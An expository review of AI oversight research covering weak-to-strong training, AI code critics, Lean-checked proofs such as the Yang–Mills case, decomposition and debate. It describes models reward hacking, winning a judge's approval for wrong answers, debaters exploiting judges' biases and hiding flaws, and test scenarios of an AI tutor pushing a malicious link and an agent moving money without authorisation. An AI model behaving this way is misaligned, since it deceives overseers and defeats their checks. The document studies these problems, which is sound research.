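A student model can most easily avoid learning its teacher's mistakes when they follow no pattern. If a labeller gets one item in ten wrong at random, no rule predicts the errors, so the best rule the student can learn is the correct one. But if the labeller always approves confident answers, a rule that favours confidence will fit the labels better than the correct rule does. Shared blind spots are systematic mistakes of this kind. This is consistent with initial experiments by Burns and colleagues, in which students did better when their supervisor's errors were harder to imitate.

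The students also began to copy their supervisors' errors as training went on. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen all the data once. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks and about 5 on reward modelling. But finding that peak requires the correct answers, which nobody has for work that people cannot judge.

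Burns and colleagues list two reasons why their test may be too easy. Future models will probably understand human behaviour very well, so they may imitate a human judge more readily than GPT-4 imitated a small AI model. GPT-4 had also learned from text by people who could do the tasks, and no such text exists for superhuman work. The experiments also left out reinforcement learning, in which a model searches for whatever scores well. They therefore show that a model trained on flawed labels need not reproduce the flaws, but they do not show that a model can optimise against a flawed judge without exploiting it.

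Later theory partly supports the hope. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a strong model can outperform its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. It attributes the main limits to the teacher's quality and to excessive training on the teacher's labels. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) identifies two ways a student can improve on its labels, by correcting some of the wrong ones and by extending what it has learned to cases the labels did not cover.

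According to Bowkis and colleagues, AI agents were working by 2026 to raise the performance gap recovered. The measure suits them because it is a single number, but it depends on a ceiling that researchers can calculate only where they already have correct answers. A developer therefore could not compute the score for the judgements that worry Bowkis and colleagues, and could only hope that the student had surpassed its teacher.

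### Training on answers that need no approval

Developers can train a model without relying on human opinion when they can check its answers another way. They can run a program against tests, compare a sum with the known result, or use software to check every step of a formal proof. Much recent training uses rewards based on such checks. The models that Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness are direct evidence for this approach, since they made fewer errors and their errors were easier to catch.

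An automatic check can have blind spots too. In 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described an early case in which an AI playing a boat-racing game learned to circle and hit the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. Anyone watching could see that something was wrong. The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues is more worrying because training against its automatic check, which consisted of two simple tests, produced wrong programs that often passed every test the evaluators wrote. How much of the task a check covers matters more than whether a person or a machine carries it out.

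The fact that models write well does not show how they will do on questions where people's judgement is systematically wrong. Some developers expect that training on more and more checkable tasks will also improve a model's judgement on tasks that can't be checked, and good writing seems to support them because nobody can define it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people can still recognise good writing when they read it, so human feedback is a reliable guide for that task.

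Training on checkable answers may also teach a model to seek its grader's approval. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for this in versions of a model from different stages of training. They gave each version invented documents about what its grader and some other authority, such as users or the law, favored, then tracked whose preferences it followed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after such training, and did not find the effect. This is a reason not to assume that every model trained this way learns to seek its grader's approval, though one failed replication on a different model does not refute the original study.

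## Trials of tools: AI critics and machine-checked proof

Reviewers can use an AI critic, which can point out possible errors and leave the verdict to them. They can also use a proof checker, which takes over part of the verdict by testing every step of a mathematical argument so that they don't have to. A critic is most useful when it points out an error that the reviewer can then confirm. If the reviewer can't confirm the error, they have to take the critic's word for it, and the critic in effect becomes the final safeguard.

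### Critics for summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an early OpenAI trial of AI critics. Paid labellers received a passage, a question about it and a summary that answered the question, and listed as many faults in the summary as they could. Some also saw up to eight criticisms written by a language model and could adopt any of them with a click. So that some flaws would be known in advance, the researchers asked other labellers to write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw. These writers later checked whether anyone had found the flaw and judged whether the other criticisms were valid.

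| Deliberately flawed summaries | Without AI criticisms | With AI criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The catch rate rose by two-thirds, though labellers still missed more than half of the planted flaws. They had no time limit and were told to take long enough to find nearly everything. The share of criticisms that were valid hardly changed, but labellers wrote more criticisms, so the number of invalid ones rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

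Labellers could usually confirm the model's criticisms. In one example, a summary sets a story in a medieval kingdom, and the model's criticism is that the setting is a video game. A reader can confirm this from the passage, where the king is called "Minecraft Steve". Most of the criticisms concerned omissions from a summary. Most of the additional faults labellers found were minor, but some were more serious.

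### Critics for code

Two years later, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticise code. The human reviewers in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) were contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python. They typically spent 50 minutes on each piece of code and could run it.

The researchers used two sets of bugs. Contractors planted the first set by editing code that ChatGPT had written, and the researchers asked them to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The second set was ChatGPT's own mistakes, which human raters had already noticed. The planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to find, but they differed from the mistakes a model makes on its own. ChatGPT's own mistakes were realistic, but they cannot reveal a shared blind spot because a person had caught every one.

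CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more planted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries, and lastly to the difficulty of the bugs. Judges who did not know who wrote each review preferred CriticGPT's to the contractors' in 63% of comparisons on natural bugs and more than 80% on planted ones.

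Many of these bugs were also easy to confirm. One program was supposed to open only files in a folder called "/safedir", and it tried to enforce this by checking whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would pass the check. A reviewer who had never thought of this could try "/safedir2" and see the problem in seconds.

#### What the person added

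The researchers also gave contractors CriticGPT's comments as a draft to edit. The resulting reviews were more thorough than those of contractors working alone and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own. But contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone. They often deleted its comments and rarely added their own.

So the person mainly helped by removing false alarms. This is useful, since checking invented bugs wastes time. But a reviewer who only deletes comments can't raise the catch rate, and lowers it whenever a deleted comment was right.

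CriticGPT's false alarms were also hard to avoid. The researchers could adjust how many comments it made, but the settings that caught more bugs also produced more invented ones. They did not know which balance would be best for training.

In a further test, CriticGPT checked training answers, mostly unrelated to code, that a human rater had called flawless. When it flagged a problem, a second person reviewed the answer and the criticism, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without criticisms, second raters gave substantially lower ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

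The two percentages describe different sets of answers, so they don't show that the critic made people four times as good at finding errors. The 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers generally. Nobody independently established which problems were real, so the critic may also have led some raters to see faults that weren't there. In the other 76% of flagged cases, the critic may have been wrong or the rater may have missed a real problem.

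### A critic in everyday use

OpenAI has since started using a more capable reviewer in its own engineering work. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can search a whole codebase and run programs, whereas CriticGPT worked from only a short piece of code. By October 2025 the new system was also checking more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company.

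The system commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent. Programmers altered the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. None of these figures measures the share of errors the system caught.

In a controlled test, the reviewer found a large share of known serious issues, and was more reliable on human-written code than on AI-written code. But the test included only issues that people had already confirmed. The same model writes and reviews the code, which is a reason for suspicion because AI models share many mistakes, even across companies. The weaker results on AI-written code are consistent with a shared blind spot, though that code may have contained harder bugs. Trębacz and colleagues conclude from the similar response rates that review remains effective, but programmers' responses are poor evidence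 about errors that nobody notices.

A similar difficulty affects reviews of older code. storaged (2026), an open-source project that maintains disk-management software, used a language model to review about 100,000 lines of code that many people had already examined. Nobody knows how many bugs that code contains, so the number of confirmed bugs could not show how many the model missed.

#### The price of confirming an error

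OpenAI deliberately accepted that its reviewer would miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as:

**value = (chance it is right × cost it saves) − cost of checking it − (chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm)**

Suppose a comment has a 40% chance of being right and would save three hours of repairs. It takes an hour to check, and a false alarm wastes another half an hour. Its value is 1.2 − 1 − 0.3, or −0.1 hours, so the reviewer should leave it out. If checking took only 15 minutes, the value would be 0.65 hours and the comment would be worth making. The rule therefore tends to suppress warnings about errors that are hard to confirm, unless the potential damage is large enough to justify the time. That may be sensible for ordinary software, but the errors that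 go unreported are often the ones a human reviewer would also struggle to find.

Checking an AI critic's comment can take even experts a long time. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz says that experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to evaluate the system found it hard to tell whether a comment on somebody else's code was correct. Several times, Trębacz dismissed a comment on familiar code and discovered only after an hour's investigation that the system had been right. A busier programmer would presumably have rejected the comment and left the bug in the code.

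Trębacz also reports that people have begun to treat the system's approval as a sign that code is safe to deploy. This risk differs from that of a bad comment, which a person can investigate. When the critic raises no objection, reviewers have nothing specific to check, just as readers had no reason to look again at a mammogram without prompts.

These trials are good evidence that a critic can help people catch more errors when a test or a source can settle the matter. They are much weaker evidence about the judgements that worry Bowkis and colleagues, such as how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a larger one. A critic might object that the small model is unrepresentative, but the reviewer cannot settle that by running a program or rereading a passage. If two critics disagree, the reviewer has to judge between them, which is the situation debate is designed for.

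### How a proof checker works

In mathematics, people can accept a result without following the argument if a program has checked a *formal proof* of it. In a formal proof, the author writes the theorem and its proof in a computer language and breaks the proof into steps small enough for the program to check. Lean is the best-known language and checker of this kind.

One simple theorem is that the square of an odd number is odd. The author defines an odd number as one that equals 2*k* + 1 for some whole number *k*. Squaring 2*k* + 1 gives 4*k*² + 4*k* + 1. To show that this is odd, the author must supply a whole number that gives 4*k*² + 4*k* + 1 when doubled and increased by one. That number is 2*k*² + 2*k*. If the author supplies 2*k*² + *k* instead, the two expressions don't match and Lean rejects the proof.

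A long proof consists of a vast number of such steps. A small program at the core of Lean, called the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check is the same whether the proof came from a student, a famous mathematician or an AI, and however its author thought of it.

Machine checking removes much of what makes a human reviewer unreliable. A person is more likely to miss an invalid step where the mathematics is hard, but the kernel applies the same rules to every step. In the covariance formula, a checker with a constant miss rate has zero covariance with any AI. A persuasive explanation also has no effect on the kernel's result.

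The mathematician Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about one of his own proofs, and a team led by Johan Commelin used Lean to check it. According to Lean (2026), the project's own site, the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, with only minor corrections needed.

AI has since made this work much faster. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, reports that Anthropic's agents took 11 days in the summer of 2026 to formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that by November they could do it in 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math formalised the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which fills tens of thousands of pages and which no one person had fully understood. In the process, it found 96 errors in 47 published papers. All were minor and correctable, but they had got through peer review.

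### The Yang–Mills proof

In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory. Physicists use such theories to describe the strong nuclear force, among other things, but nobody had shown that one is mathematically well defined in the four dimensions of space and time. OpenAI gave a Lean proof and a written version to a committee of five physicists chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross. Lausson (2026) reports in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the committee planned to release the Lean version first and the 1,147 written pages later.

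The committee did not need to follow those pages to find out whether the proof was valid. A computer settles that question, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in their statement of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. It was harder to establish whether the AI had proved the theorem that OpenAI had announced. According to an earlier statement by Douglas and colleagues, dated 3 November, the committee compared the formal definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and checked that the Lean version matched the written one.

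The comparison showed that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The proof was correct, but proving that theorem alone would not have justified the announcement. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the AI's work passed them.

The committee also found that the AI's work did not properly credit the earlier research it relied on. Lean could not have detected this, because a proof's validity does not depend on who had the ideas.

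| Question | Who or what settled it |
|---|---|
| Does the theorem follow from the definitions? | Lean |
| Do the definitions match the standard ones? | The committee |
| Is the theorem strong enough to support the announcement? | The committee, which found the first version too weak |
| Does the work credit earlier research? | The committee, which found that it does not do so properly |

This is the clearest counterexample to the claim that people cannot oversee work beyond their ability. The physicists could accept or reject a proof they had not been able to find, without having to trust the AI or check every step themselves. They did have to understand the question precisely, but that is much easier than understanding the answer.

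The process still relied on human review. The committee judged that the stronger tests were sufficient, and all five members could have missed an error in that judgement. But they had far less to judge than the whole proof. The committee has also released the material, so other experts can look for anything it overlooked.

### When the formal statement is wrong

A proof checker protects against some mistakes in the statement of a theorem but not others. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, gives the example of someone trying to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so an author who forgets to exclude zero has written a false statement. Lean will accept it as a statement, but nobody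 will be able to prove it, so someone should notice the mistake.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous because it makes the proof easier. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the author accidentally defined "prime" to mean "odd", the statement would be trivially true, since every even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would accept the proof, and a reader who didn't check the definition might believe that someone had proved the conjecture. An AI under pressure to produce accepted proofs has a reason to prefer such statements, whether or not anyone intended it.

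People can also assume that Lean has checked more than it has. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. Xena counts 290 results that came with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, a question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from the paper, so Lean has not checked the proof of the conjecture. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main result, so this was not deception, but someone who knew only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed that Lean had checked its main theorem.

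Reading the statement may also be a large task. Xena reports that the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. Its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. Axiom's proof is the best evidence that the statement is right, since a wrong definition would probably have made such an exact classification impossible to prove. That reasoning is much less reassuring for a theorem that a mistake could weaken.

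The checker can fail too, though this is the easier problem to manage. Lean has had a *soundness bug*, a fault in the kernel that could let it accept a proof of something false. Other people can export a proof and run it through an independent checker, which would need a matching fault to make the same mistake. Running the check may also be difficult. The Xena post describes running out of memory while trying to check the 13 million lines behind Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The check succeeded only on a 96-core machine that Anthropic provided.

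### Goals that nobody can state formally

Proof checking can work outside pure mathematics when people can write down exactly what they want. The programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues could have specified that a member's balance must equal approved charges minus refunds, with cancelled amounts ignored. No valid proof could then have shown that the faulty function met the specification. But if whoever wrote the specification had also forgotten about refunds, the function might have passed with a valid proof.

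The requirement that an AI system be safe to deploy is far harder to write down. The statement could describe a language model exactly, because the model is a mathematical object, but it would also have to define harm and describe the people, computers and institutions the system will affect. A proof would hold only for the world as described. If the description left out some way of causing harm, the theorem would be too weak, as OpenAI's first Yang–Mills test was, and the proof would not reveal the omission.

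The Yang–Mills committee could recognise the weakness because physicists already had standard definitions to compare with the AI's. No standard definition exists of a system that is safe to deploy, or of one that does not secretly pursue its own goals. People would have to judge whether a proposed definition captured what they meant, which is what Bowkis and colleagues call a fuzzy task. An AI could help write the definition, but the reviewer would then be checking the AI's account of safety instead of its account of one system.

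Proof can still leave reviewers with less to check. A company might prove that the software around an AI agent cannot send data to the internet, assuming the hardware works as described. Reviewers would no longer have to look for mistakes in that part of the code. They would still have to decide whether blocking the internet was enough, and a proof about the software can't settle that because it depends on what the safeguard is for.

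### Evidence from inside the model

Critics and proof checkers examine an AI's output, but researchers can also examine the internal calculations that produce it. This evidence doesn't come from the output, so a persuasive answer won't necessarily distort it. Trębacz includes monitoring internal activity as one of several layers of oversight, along with code review and restrictions on what an agent can do.

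In the summary experiments, Saunders and colleagues found that their models were better at distinguishing good answers from flawed ones than at writing criticisms that explained the flaws. This gap did not clearly narrow in larger models. A person who relied on the written criticisms would therefore miss some errors that the model could detect but did not explain.

It is uncertain how much of such information inspection can recover. *Position* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links factual knowledge to specific neurons but finds that reasoning patterns are spread across a network in ways that make them hard to inspect. If this is right, inspection will be hardest for the kind of judgement where reviewers most need help. Tests of methods for detecting deception inside a model also have the same weakness as tests that use planted flaws, because researchers can use only deceptions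 that people have noticed or staged.

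## Trials of decomposition and debate

*Decomposition* means splitting a judgement that is too hard for a reviewer into smaller ones that the reviewer can make. For example, a reviewer who cannot judge a long argument as a whole may still be able to judge its parts. If people could split every hard judgement this way, the limits of human review would matter much less.

### From small judgements to large ones

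Three proposals from 2018 apply this idea to AI. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes *iterated amplification*. Developers first train a model to imitate a person answering small questions. The person then splits a larger question into parts, gives them to copies of the model and combines the answers. The developers train a second model to imitate this team, and the person can use copies of that model for a still larger question. As Beth Barnes explains on the podcast AXRP (2021), each round adds a level to the tree of subtasks that the model imitates. If every question splits into five, four levels of splitting produce 625 small questions, but the person only ever has to split one question and combine five answers. Christiano and colleagues tested the method only on algorithmic problems, which are easier to split cleanly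 than most human judgements.

In *recursive reward modelling*, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in the same year, people train AI assistants on tasks they can evaluate themselves, such as checking the facts in a book or summarising its plot. They then use those assistants to help evaluate something harder, such as the book as a whole.

The third proposal is *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a less capable judge, who may be a person. The judge does not have to examine every part of an argument, because each debater has a reason to attack the other's weakest point.

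Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a large change to a company's software. One AI system has written the change and defends it, while another looks for faults:

1. The critic says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The author traces the function through that input and arrives at the right value.
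3. The critic disputes one step of the trace, where the function calls a software library, and says that the library behaves differently.
4. The author cites the library's documentation.
5. The critic replies that the documentation does not match the version installed on the production system.

A person can now look up the installed version and settle the dispute without reading the rest of the code. Debaters who halve the disputed part of a million-step argument each round need only about 20 rounds to reach a single step.

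But the judge has learned only whether this one objection is sound. If the version is the right one, the software may still contain a bug that the critic did not find. The method therefore needs both a critic that can find the flaw and a judge who can recognise it.

### When an AI splits the questions

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested decomposition with human raters. They assembled 1,886 questions from nine datasets covering factual and expert knowledge, reasoning, long texts and deception by AI systems. They dropped one dataset from the main analysis because the AI, GPT-5-mini, answered 98.3% of it correctly. On the remaining test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, while the majority vote of three raters was right 49.9% of the time. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, less than a third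 of the AI's errors. The best rule for choosing between the two answers raised accuracy by just 0.4 percentage points.

The researchers then gave new groups of raters one of two kinds of help on the questions where the AI was least confident. Some saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy was 38.3% with this help and 28.4% without it, while the AI alone scored 37.7%. The improvement was 17.4 points on questions the AI had got right but only 5.3 points on its errors, a difference that could be due to chance. This is still better than the result in the study by Shi and colleagues, whose raters did much worse on the AI's errors when they saw its candidate answers.

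Other raters worked by *subtask delegation*. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks on average, answered them and gave a confidence level for each answer. Raters had to answer the subtasks on which its confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total, and could change its other answers. GPT-5-mini then combined the answers into a final one.

| Dataset | Questions | People alone | AI alone | Delegation |
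|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual look-ups (FACTS Search) | 20 | 45% | 30% | 55% |
| Questions on long stories (QuALITY) | 16 | 38% | 63% | 63% |
| Very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 11 | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| Reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench) | 46 | 28% | 26% | 26% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 12 | 50% | 33% | 8% |
| Deception: Hidden Agenda | 7 | 57% | 86% | 0% |
| Deception: SHADE-Arena | 6 | 17% | 83% | 0% |
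| Deception: Web of Lies | 4 | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| All | 122 | 35% | 38% | 30% |

Delegation scored 10, 25 and 18 points higher than people working alone on the first three datasets, but lower overall. The samples were small, so the 18-point gain amounts to two more correct answers out of 11.

The factual look-ups are the best evidence for decomposition. Many require several separate facts, such as which politician joined a certain council in the year of some other event. People can look up each fact by itself, and they handled almost half of the subtasks in this dataset. On the long stories, raters had to answer only 0.5% of the subtasks, and delegation scored exactly as well as the AI alone, so the 25-point gain there probably has little to do with human judgement.

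On the three deception datasets, delegation got all 17 questions wrong, while people working alone got nine right and the AI alone got 14. Xu and colleagues traced the errors to how GPT-5-mini split the questions. In one conversation, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click on a malicious link while giving gardening advice. GPT-5-mini turned this into ten subtasks on topics such as weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away. None covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, the question the raters were supposed to help answer. In another case, an agent had moved money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks, answered them all confidently and left none for a person.

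Xu and colleagues conclude that delegation helps when a task consists of independent parts and does harm when someone has to consider the task as a whole. They suggest telling the AI to include subtasks about whether an assistant's behaviour fits its stated purpose. That might well fix the problem in a test of deception, where everyone knows to look for deception, but a reviewer of ordinary work may not know to ask about it.

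Raters also can't help with the hard parts of a well-split question if those parts never reach them. On some of the science questions, GPT-5-mini was 90% to 100% confident about every subtask and passed none to a rater, yet its final answer was wrong. In some logic puzzles, it translated each character's statement into formal logic but did not make solving the puzzle a subtask. It solved the puzzle itself when it combined the answers, after the raters had finished.

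In this trial, splitting questions moved the blind spots into the choice of subtasks, the subtasks the AI kept for itself, and the final combination. The trial tested only one way of splitting questions, with one fairly small model and non-expert raters, so a different setup could do better. But anyone who proposes decomposition as a safeguard still has to say who checks those three parts of the process.

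### Debate with human judges

Debate offers a partial answer, because an opponent can object that the other side has left out the real question. Researchers usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human judges answered questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Debate worked better than consultancy when skilled humans debated, but not when GPT-4 did. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between AI models also helped both human judges and weaker AI judges in this setting. Later that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a much wider range of tasks, using only AI judges. When the judge could see the same material as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat asking the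 judge for an answer directly.

These early successes may therefore owe a lot to the debaters' ability to quote from a text that the judge could not see. Quoting is useful, but it addresses a lack of information rather than a lack of judgement. A reviewer with a shared blind spot may have all the evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion.

More recent trials have tested human judges under harder conditions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Their accuracy rose by 6.9 percentage points to 70.1% with debate, but fell by 1.3 points with a single adviser.

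In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know about, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". About half of the human judges started with a false general belief about their topic. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers also tested the debates on AI judges without giving them any false beliefs.

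| Judge | Format | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

This is good evidence that debate can correct people's mistakes, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. People in the debate condition also started lower, by chance, than those in the other conditions, so part of their improvement may be regression to the mean. Another group rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading debates, which suggests that the benefit is real, though the rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

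Adding judges helped somewhat. When the researchers combined the judges' verdicts in a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further.

Diversity mattered more in panels of AI judges. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while judges in a mistaken minority corrected theirs 8.6% of the time. In panels of seven drawn from different models, correct minorities gave up their answer 11.1% of the time and mistaken ones corrected theirs 27.8% of the time. This supports the reply that varied reviewers can make up for one another's blind spots, but the evidence covers only AI judges, and the researchers had instructed some of them to hold false beliefs.

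#### Debaters who exploit the judge

A debater can exploit a weakness that human judges share. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and decide which of two suspects was guilty. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: repeating an early piece of information to anchor the reader, arguing fallaciously, using needless jargon or writing more. These tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

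Only 30% of judges correctly identified the side using a trick. Those who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the correct suspect spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each of the four stories had a fixed order, so the stories themselves may account for some of the difference.

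Liu and colleagues told the debaters which tricks to use and kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one of six AI models. The experiment therefore shows that people are vulnerable to such tricks, but it does not measure how often an AI would use them unprompted. Training could make them more common if debaters are rewarded for winning, because a debater could learn that long answers win without understanding human psychology.

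### AI judges and debate training

Debate between AI systems could also make the AI's work more reliable before a person sees it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps a weaker AI judge tell whether a solution to a programming or logic problem is correct. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed solution. Judges scored 7 to 16 points higher in three of five model pairings when they heard from a critic as well as the solution's author, rather than from the author alone, and the critic made no difference in the other two.

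The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but this pattern is what one would expect if the critic and judge struggled with the same cases, since the critic would then have little to add.

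Debate can also counter the selection effect, in which training rewards whatever the judge fails to notice. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems using a weaker AI judge's verdicts. Without a critic, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the same model also played a critic arguing against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and did not decline with further training. Training on the correct answers instead of the judge's verdicts gave 77.3%.

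The two-point gain in accuracy is modest. It matters more that accuracy did not decline, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

In early runs, the critics also exploited the judge's preference for length, writing longer and longer critiques and winning almost every debate. The researchers stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though that can also prevent a critic from properly explaining a complicated objection. No human judges took part, so the experiment does not show whether people would remain reliable under the same pressure.

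### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a more basic difficulty, after trials in which people played both the debaters and the judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem* and had no solution to it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use prime numbers to illustrate the problem. In their example, a number hundreds of digits long is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that it is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. A dishonest debater says that the number is prime, divides all the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these ten claims is false but cannot tell which, and has to pick one to dispute.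 If the honest debater picks a true claim, the judge finds nothing wrong with it and sides with the dishonest debater.

Every small judgement the judge makes in this example is correct, but the false argument still wins because nobody can direct the judge to the false step. The problem can also arise without deliberate dishonesty. An AI that writes a long safety assessment may include an error that neither it nor its critic can locate, even if both have reason to doubt the conclusion.

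### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond with a version of debate in which the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One AI system, the *prover*, splits its argument into smaller claims. The other, the *estimator*, states how likely each claim is to be true. The prover must then choose a claim and say whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The two repeat the process on that claim until they reach a question small enough for a person to answer. The prover gets a reward for correctly pointing out errors in the probabilities, and a larger reward for larger errors.

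With the ten ranges, the estimator can assign each claim a 90% chance of being true and still reject the argument, because one of the claims is certainly false. A flaw that nobody can find therefore counts against the prover, which made the argument. The prover can beat this estimate only if it can identify the false claim. Otherwise, it will usually choose a true claim, for which 90% is only ten points too low. If it splits that claim into ten and hides the flaw again, the error shrinks to about one point.

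The cost falls on honest provers, whose arguments the estimator can also defeat by expressing a little doubt about many claims. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if the argument is *stable*, which means that small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the whole. If every claim has at most a probability ε of being different from the truth, then:

**chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε**

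The number ρ measures how sensitive the argument is. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn this conclusion, so ρ is 4. If an argument has ten steps that must all be true, and each has a 1% chance of being false, the conclusion can have a 10% chance of failing, so ρ is 10.

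The theorem guarantees an honest prover a reward of 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels of splitting. With three levels, that is 1/256 for the drug studies and 1/10,000 for the ten-step argument. The guaranteed reward is therefore much smaller for arguments in which everything depends on every step. A long mathematical proof is one example, and a program such as Lean is a better way to check it if someone can state it formally.

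The method may reject a sound argument if the argument is not stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues tolerate this error because accepting a false argument is more dangerous. In their theorem, an honest estimator with computing power comparable to the prover's can avoid losing to a false argument, whether or not the argument is stable. But the computing power required rises steeply with the number of claims at each level, so the prover can split the argument into only a few claims at a time.

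In an earlier version of the paper, the definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem. Three of the six authors found the error and corrected the definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have not tested whether AI systems trained in this way would behave as the corrected theorem predicts.

### When the smallest question is still too hard

The theorem also assumes that humans answer the smallest questions correctly. These answers are the only source of ground truth in its model of debate. If people consistently misjudge some kind of small question, a dishonest prover has a reason to steer the debate towards it. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues showing that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, though a diverse jury might reduce the risk.

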